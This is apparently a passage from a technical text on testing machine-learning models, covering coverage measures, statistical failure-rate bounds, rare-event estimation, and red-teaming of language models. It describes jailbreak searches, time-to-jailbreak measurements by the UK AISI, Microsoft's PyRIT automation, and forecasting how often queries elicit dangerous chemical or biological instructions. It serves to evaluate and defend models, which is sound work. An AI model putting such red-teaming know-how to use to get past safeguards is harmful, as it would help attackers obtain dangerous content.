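The more fundamental disagreement is over the tests that NLC passed. Kim and colleagues deny that a set of successful attacks should have higher coverage than a set of ordinary pictures, a position they summarise as "Coverage ≠ fault-revealing capability". In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a large collection of tests that all pass. Similarly, a set of only attacks may find many failures while leaving most of the network's normal behaviour untested.

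This objection also affects how to read the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which kept each set the same size, so every attacked picture replaced an ordinary one. If coverage is supposed to measure the breadth of the tests, it might reasonably stay the same or fall after such a replacement. The negative correlations refute the claim that higher coverage means more failures, but they don't show that coverage is a poor measure of breadth.

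Researchers who validate coverage on attacks can reasonably answer that developers measure coverage in the hope of finding failures. If a measure does not reflect thousands of known failures, there is little reason to think it would help find unknown ones. The comparison with a crashing program is also imperfect, because Yuan and colleagues used large sets of attacks on pictures from every class rather than comparing one attack with 10,000 ordinary tests.

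Part of the dispute goes away if we consider only attacks added to an existing test set, because the old tests remain and no breadth is lost. A measure of breadth should then rise if the new attack makes the network behave in a way that no earlier test did. Neuron coverage fails even this modest requirement in the four-neuron example, where the attacked frog activates a new combination of neurons but coverage stays at 100%.

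Yuan and colleagues treated pictures with weak changes as poor tests because the network's answers stayed the same, so the pictures caused no errors. Kim and colleagues also question this judgment. They argue that weak changes push pictures closer to the border between two labels, where a later version of the network might well go wrong, so a high coverage figure for these pictures could be correct.

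To support this, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by introducing mistakes that developers make, such as a badly chosen training setting. The ordinary test pictures exposed 44 of these versions, and weakly altered pictures exposed 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better tests, but it suggests they aren't much worse. Yuan and colleagues had expected their altered set to score lower partly because it was a tenth the size of the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues altered the ordinary test set itself, so their result doesn't directly contradict that expectation.

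They make a similar argument about the noisy copies, based on how often neurons produce each level of output. Copies of 100 randomly chosen pictures closely resembled the full test set, while copies of 100 pictures from a single cluster resembled it far less. By this standard, a small set can represent a large one. But averages over thousands of pictures hide rare ones, and the network may fail on those, so a tester looking for unusual weaknesses would still have good reason to prefer 10,000 different photographs.

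Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider most adversarial inputs unrealistic. They cite studies in which coverage correlated with errors when the test sets included adversarial inputs but not when all the inputs were natural. This objection is strong for developers concerned with ordinary use, but it matters less to those who expect attacks, since an attacker has no reason to send natural pictures.

Both sides accept that a coverage measure can be judged by whether it helps a program find failures. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test pictures and had a program alter them repeatedly, such as by rotating or blurring them. The program kept a new picture if it raised coverage and the change stayed within set limits. With NLC as the guide, a larger share of the altered pictures caused errors than with any other coverage measure or with random changes. Kim and colleagues, who criticise much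 of the rest of the paper, call this part properly designed. NLC may therefore be useful for guiding an automated search, even if developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

To compare test sets, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with a small set and adding tests in stages, so that each set contains the previous one and is at least as strong. Researchers could then check whether coverage rises when the tests expose more faults. Kim and colleagues would prefer to use faults from real projects, but nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection, so they suggest using deliberately introduced faults for now.

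## What coverage, failure rates and expert search can each establish

High coverage with no failures shows that the tests exercised most of the model, but even a perfect coverage measure would not show how often the model will fail once people use it. An estimated failure rate indicates this for one stated kind of input. An expert's search doesn't measure how often the model fails, but it may find failures that a random sample would almost never contain.

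The table compares what a developer can claim after relying on each of them.

| | Test coverage | Estimated failure rate | Expert search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers count | The neurons, output ranges or branches that the tests exercised | Failures among inputs drawn from a stated distribution | The different failures that people found |
| What it means to see no failures | The tests reached those parts of the model without a failure | The rate is probably below a known limit, for inputs drawn the same way | These people found nothing in the time they had |
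| When to stop | At a target figure, which someone has to choose | When the limit is low enough for the model's intended use | When new kinds of failure become rare, or the budget runs out |
| Whether another team would get the same answer | Yes, with the same tests and settings | Roughly, with the same distribution and test oracle | Often not |

### Limits from random tests

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs at random from those that users send, runs the model on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001 and smaller when p is higher. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such inputs. In general, after n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

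This guarantee holds however large the model or its input space is, but a service that handles a million inputs a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tests.

A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 630. If the developer then retrains the model to repair that fault, the limit has to be estimated again from a new random sample, because retraining may have changed the model's behaviour on any input. The limit also depends on the test oracle. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, a clean run of 3,000 tests puts the true rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

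The biggest restriction is that the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, the panda classifier would probably pass 3,000 tests with random noise and still misclassify the first image altered with the fast gradient sign method.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate what an attacker would spend on average to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the forbidden requests in a field. For some models and fields, none of the candidate jailbreaks was universal. In those cases it reports, with 95% confidence, that finding one would cost at least $14,200.

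Even when every attack in a test fails, the result can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. If 300 candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such candidates work, so an attacker would have to try more than 100 on average, though a lucky one might need only five. This limit assumes that the attacker draws from the same pool of candidates, so it doesn't apply to someone who invents a new kind of jailbreak.

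### Estimating rare failures

When failures are rare, testers look for ways to see more of them without losing track of how rare they are. In importance sampling, the tester deliberately draws dangerous inputs too often and then corrects for it. If p(x) is the chance of meeting input x in ordinary use and q(x) is the chance of drawing it in the test, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the tests that failed

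Uesato and colleagues used the same weights, p(x)/q(x), in their tests of simulated agents.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed combining importance sampling with the kind of range calculation that verifiers use. Their program calculates which inputs could make the network fail. Because the calculated ranges are too wide, this region also contains many harmless inputs, so the program samples from it to estimate what fraction cause failures. If the region held 0.1% of all inputs and 2% of the samples from it failed, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 50,000. The calculation rules out failures outside the region, which an expert's hunch about a weak region cannot do.

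Importance sampling works badly when inputs have many dimensions, as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) note in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The weight of a small colour photograph can be the product of 3,072 ratios, one for each pixel value. Even if every ratio is only 1.01, the product is about 19 trillion, so a few photographs can dominate the estimate.

Webb and colleagues used a different method, adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It needs a score that shows how close each input came to causing a failure, with zero or more meaning that it did. The method works as follows:

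1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and note the lowest score among them.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the noted score.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the inputs cause failures.
5. Multiply the shares that survived each round by the share that failed in the last one.

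If the program keeps the best tenth six times and 40% of the inputs then fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Random testing would take 2.5 million tests on average to find one failure.

Webb and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already verified that the network violated 172 of 500 properties for some inputs and never violated the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Testing 10 billion random inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172. For those eight, a developer would probably have been right to conclude from the random tests that the failure rate was below 3 in 10 billion, but would have been wrong to conclude that the network never failed.

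The estimates can also show changes that a yes-or-no proof would not show. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as a training method made it more resistant to pixel changes of up to a tenth of the full range. Its resistance to changes of up to two tenths also improved, but its resistance to changes of up to three tenths began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable when there is a capable attacker. The program would run forever on a network that never fails, so it stops and returns zero once its estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum. In the digit experiment that minimum was very low, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But an attacker who can change each value in a small colour photograph by at most one level has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants to choose from. If 10¹³⁰⁰ of them fooled the classifier, a random variant would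 do so with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶⁶. The program would then return zero, even though a gradient attack might find one of those variants in seconds.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next try. A single test will almost certainly miss this failure. But a tester can measure the probability of a bad answer to each request, and these probabilities are informative even when no test has produced a bad answer.

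In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used elicitation probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developer could test. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people send more queries.

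Write Q(n) for the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst probability to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern:

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

The estimates of C and k come from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. As an invented example, suppose the tester has 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest probability, which stands for the worst of 100 queries, is one in a million, and the highest is one in 10,000. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it will shrink by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

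| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of a bad answer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

All 1,000 test queries look harmless, but someone who sent 100,000 queries of the same kind could expect to find one that succeeds in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the queries, and each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is useful, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely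 reassures the developer. Forecasts from a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped curve were too low 72% of the time.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. An expert searching for a single striking jailbreak could easily overlook this combined risk.

Forecasts can also replace a little of the expert's work. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed budget who can either generate attacks with an expensive language model or generate many more with a cheap one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that was usually better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

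All of this assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt to the model, and that they haven't studied what happens then. They also point out that the alternative, searching directly for the worst failures, may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones if the search is directed at the wrong place.

### What an expert's search can show

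A failure that an expert finds proves a weakness, however the expert thought of the input, because anyone can run the input again and check the output. But if an expert picks 3,000 tests by hand and the model passes them all, that doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The rule of three assumes that each test has the same chance of revealing a failure as an input from ordinary use. Experts try to choose tests with a better chance, and if they always succeeded, 3,000 clean tests would suggest an even lower failure rate. But nobody can check whether they succeeded without already knowing where the failures are. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of its users' messages, all of them in Welsh, and a team that speaks no Welsh tests it with 3,000 adversarial messages in English. The team will find no failures, though the chance that 3,000 randomly sampled user messages would contain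 none is about 10⁻⁶⁷.

Finding a failure by hand also tells testers little about how common such failures are. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Microsoft. (Red teaming is the security industry's term for attacking a system to test it.) When the Microsoft team finds a prompt that produces a harmful response, they may not know how likely it or similar prompts are to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Repeating prompts solves part of this problem. To examine gender bias in an image generator, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. This gives a rate for those prompts, but not for the prompts that users will write.

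Results also depend on who is testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined public accounts of six exercises at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the hacker conference DEF CON. Some used crowds of volunteers or paid workers, who typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Others used chosen specialists with far more time. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harms that needed more complicated attacks may have gone untested. The specialists chose different risks and explored them in more depth.

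Testers who keep returning to one kind of failure learn little about other kinds, just like a program that keeps returning to its single worst input. Feffer and colleagues note that developers often keep instructions vague in the hope that testers will try different things, but that this doesn't always work. Specific instructions, however, steer everyone towards what the organisers already had in mind.

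A larger team doesn't help with a blind spot that all its members share. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most AI research takes place in Western settings and that most safety tests are in English. When their team tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its refusals in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but they say less widely used languages need further study. They also observe that researchers have focused heavily on gradient attacks on chatbots, while real attackers mostly use simpler tricks. An expert trained on the research literature might therefore begin with the wrong attacks.

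Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by the risks they examined. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that almost everyone would condemn, such as leaking private information. These counts suggest that researchers tend to study the same kinds of risk, though they don't show how much testing companies do in private.

The six exercises involved different models as well as different people, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. A better study would give several teams the same model and the same number of hours, and compare their lists of failures.

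### Estimating what the testers missed

Two overlapping lists are enough to estimate roughly how much both teams missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have also used it in inspections, and *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on that use.

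Suppose one tester finds 20 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds 15, and that 10 weaknesses are on both lists. The second tester's list contains 10 weaknesses that the first tester also found, or two thirds of it. If that list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first tester found about two thirds of them, so the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the testers have found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain.

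If the two testers think alike, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 60 weaknesses, 20 of them obvious and 40 obscure. The first tester finds 16 obvious and 4 obscure ones, and the second finds 12 obvious and 3 obscure ones. Their totals are again 20 and 15. If each tester's finds are random within each group, the two will share about 10, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is still about 30, half the true number.

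The estimate can also be too high. If one tester examines images and the other text, they will share few findings, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate. Chance also matters, since an overlap of 8 instead of 10 would raise the estimate from 30 to 37.5. The method works best when testers work independently, search the same areas and have different habits, but this combination is hard to arrange.

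Good-Turing estimation needs only one list, as long as it records how often each kind of failure turned up. If 25 kinds of failure appeared exactly once in a list of 500 findings, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about 25/500, or 5%.

To see why, let pᵢ be the probability that a finding is of kind i. For the next finding to be the first of kind i, that kind has to be absent from all n earlier findings and then turn up. The chance that the next finding is new is therefore

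Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among n findings is

Σ n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing this number by n gives almost the same sum as the first formula, with an exponent that differs by one. We can therefore estimate how much remains unseen from the number of kinds seen once, without knowing how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to software testing by treating paths through a program as species and fuzzing as a survey of them. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library that many web browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, none of which had crashed the program, 95 paths had been found only once and the estimate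 had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

A crash would have counted as a new species, so Böhme treats the second figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a limit about 30 times lower, if the inputs were independent draws. But the Good-Turing figure also covers behaviour other than crashes, so testers can use it to judge whether to continue testing.

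Böhme also estimated the total number of paths from those seen once and those seen twice, using a formula called Chao1:

total = paths found + ((n − 1)/n) · (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

At 12 hours, 70 paths had appeared twice, so the estimate was about 6,370. By 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the second estimate was about 4% too low.

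Estimates like these are less reliable with the short lists that human testers produce. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which applies the idea to what language models know, warns that the Good-Turing estimate has extremely high variance. If one kind appears exactly once among 20 findings, the estimate is also 5%, but there could easily have been zero or three such kinds, which would give 0% or 15%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tries several methods on 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question. Chao1 and a similar formula gave numbers that were too high, because they estimate how many kinds exist in total and the task was to predict how many new kinds the next few answers would contain.

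Testers of models must also decide when two failures are of the same kind, and a tester who draws finer distinctions will have more kinds seen only once and so a higher estimate. The 5% is the chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind, so the chance for the next test is lower. If only 1 test in 20 finds a failure, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 0.25%.

The estimate also assumes that the search continues in the same way. Böhme says his figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Forecasts can be wrong even for a fuzzer, because it adjusts its search to what it has found. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, Böhme's formula predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. A human tester who has a good idea would likewise find more than forecast. A low estimate is therefore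 a good reason to stop the present search, but it is weak evidence about what a different tester would find.

### A plan that combines them

A tester can use one test budget for both random testing and following up an expert's hunch, if the results are kept separate and weighted. Suppose an expert suspects that the model is weak in a region containing 1% of users' inputs. The tester draws 200 test inputs at random from inside that region and 800 at random from outside it.

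| Part of the input space | Share of inputs | Tests | Failures | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's region | 1% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Everything else | 99% | 800 | 0 | 0% | 0.37% |

The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the shares:

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.02%

The same weighting turns the upper limits into an overall limit:

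0.01 × 4.5% + 0.99 × 0.37% ≈ 0.4%

(Each limit could be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence that both hold is only 90% or so. Raising it to 95% would push the overall limit to about 0.5%.)

The true rate could thus be 20 times the estimate. Every known failure is in the expert's region, but that region adds very little to the uncertainty. About nine tenths of the limit comes from the part where the tester saw no failures.

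The best use of another 200 tests therefore depends on what the developer wants. Tests inside the region would probably reveal about four more failures, which would help with a repair, but the overall limit would hardly change. Tests outside it would probably reveal no failures, and the limit would fall to about 0.34%. If the tester had ignored the expert and drawn all 1,000 tests at random from users' inputs, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing no failures. The limit would then have been 0.3%, slightly lower than with the combined plan, but the developer would not have known of any failures to fix.

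The plan works only if the tester sets the region's boundaries before running the 200 tests and knows what share of users' inputs the region contains. If the share is really 3%, the estimated failure rate is 0.06%. An attacker who discovers the region would succeed about once in 50 tries, whatever share of inputs it contains.

### What practitioners do

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that as the number of products grew, the team went from testing entirely by hand to relying heavily on PyRIT, a program it built that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks automatically and scores the responses. Automation lets the team try many more attacks, and repeated runs help it estimate how likely a failure is.

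People still decide what to look for. The team starts from a harm that a product might do and works backwards to the ways of causing it, so it tests the same language model differently as a writing assistant and as a tool for summarising patients' records. People also judge the model's answers when a program can't. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for recognising hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has asked specialists instead.

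Microsoft keeps red teaming separate from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions run by other teams at the company. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models but cover only harms that someone has already defined. The red team looks for new harms, which can then be added to later benchmarks. This division is sensible, but Bullwinkel and colleagues present it as a lesson from experience and don't compare what people and automation found for the same effort.

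In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which gives some support to using human testers. No developer withheld its model because of the findings. The developers proposed repairs instead, often without publishing enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the repairs worked. Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers should agree beforehand on what level of risk is acceptable, since it is otherwise hard to know how to respond to a finding.

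The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long its experts take to get past their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the earlier system, and over 7 hours on the later one. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so counting vulnerable systems would have shown no progress.

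Hours are a sensible unit because they give some indication of the effort an attack would take. But the comparison uses only one search per system. If a tester had the same small chance of success in every minute, two equally well-defended systems would show a gap this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Assuming that constant chance, the true ratio between these two systems could be anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. A real difference is more likely than the numbers alone suggest, because the earlier system was broken with a publicly known trick, while the later one required a new attack.

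The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That description is generous because it rests on two systems and one kind of request. AISI says that progress has been much more limited for some systems and for requests outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, the time needed to jailbreak recent models from different companies ranges from about 30 minutes to five hours.

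Expert hours also leave out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It also says the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request. Six hours with such a program is a different amount of effort from six hours of typing prompts by hand, and a team with worse software might need much longer.

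Counting testing hours requires some estimation when many people test from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) divides the calendar into short intervals and counts a tester as active in any interval in which they sent at least one query. The researchers chose the interval length so that the total matched the hours testers reported in a survey, and they acknowledge that people may overstate their time.
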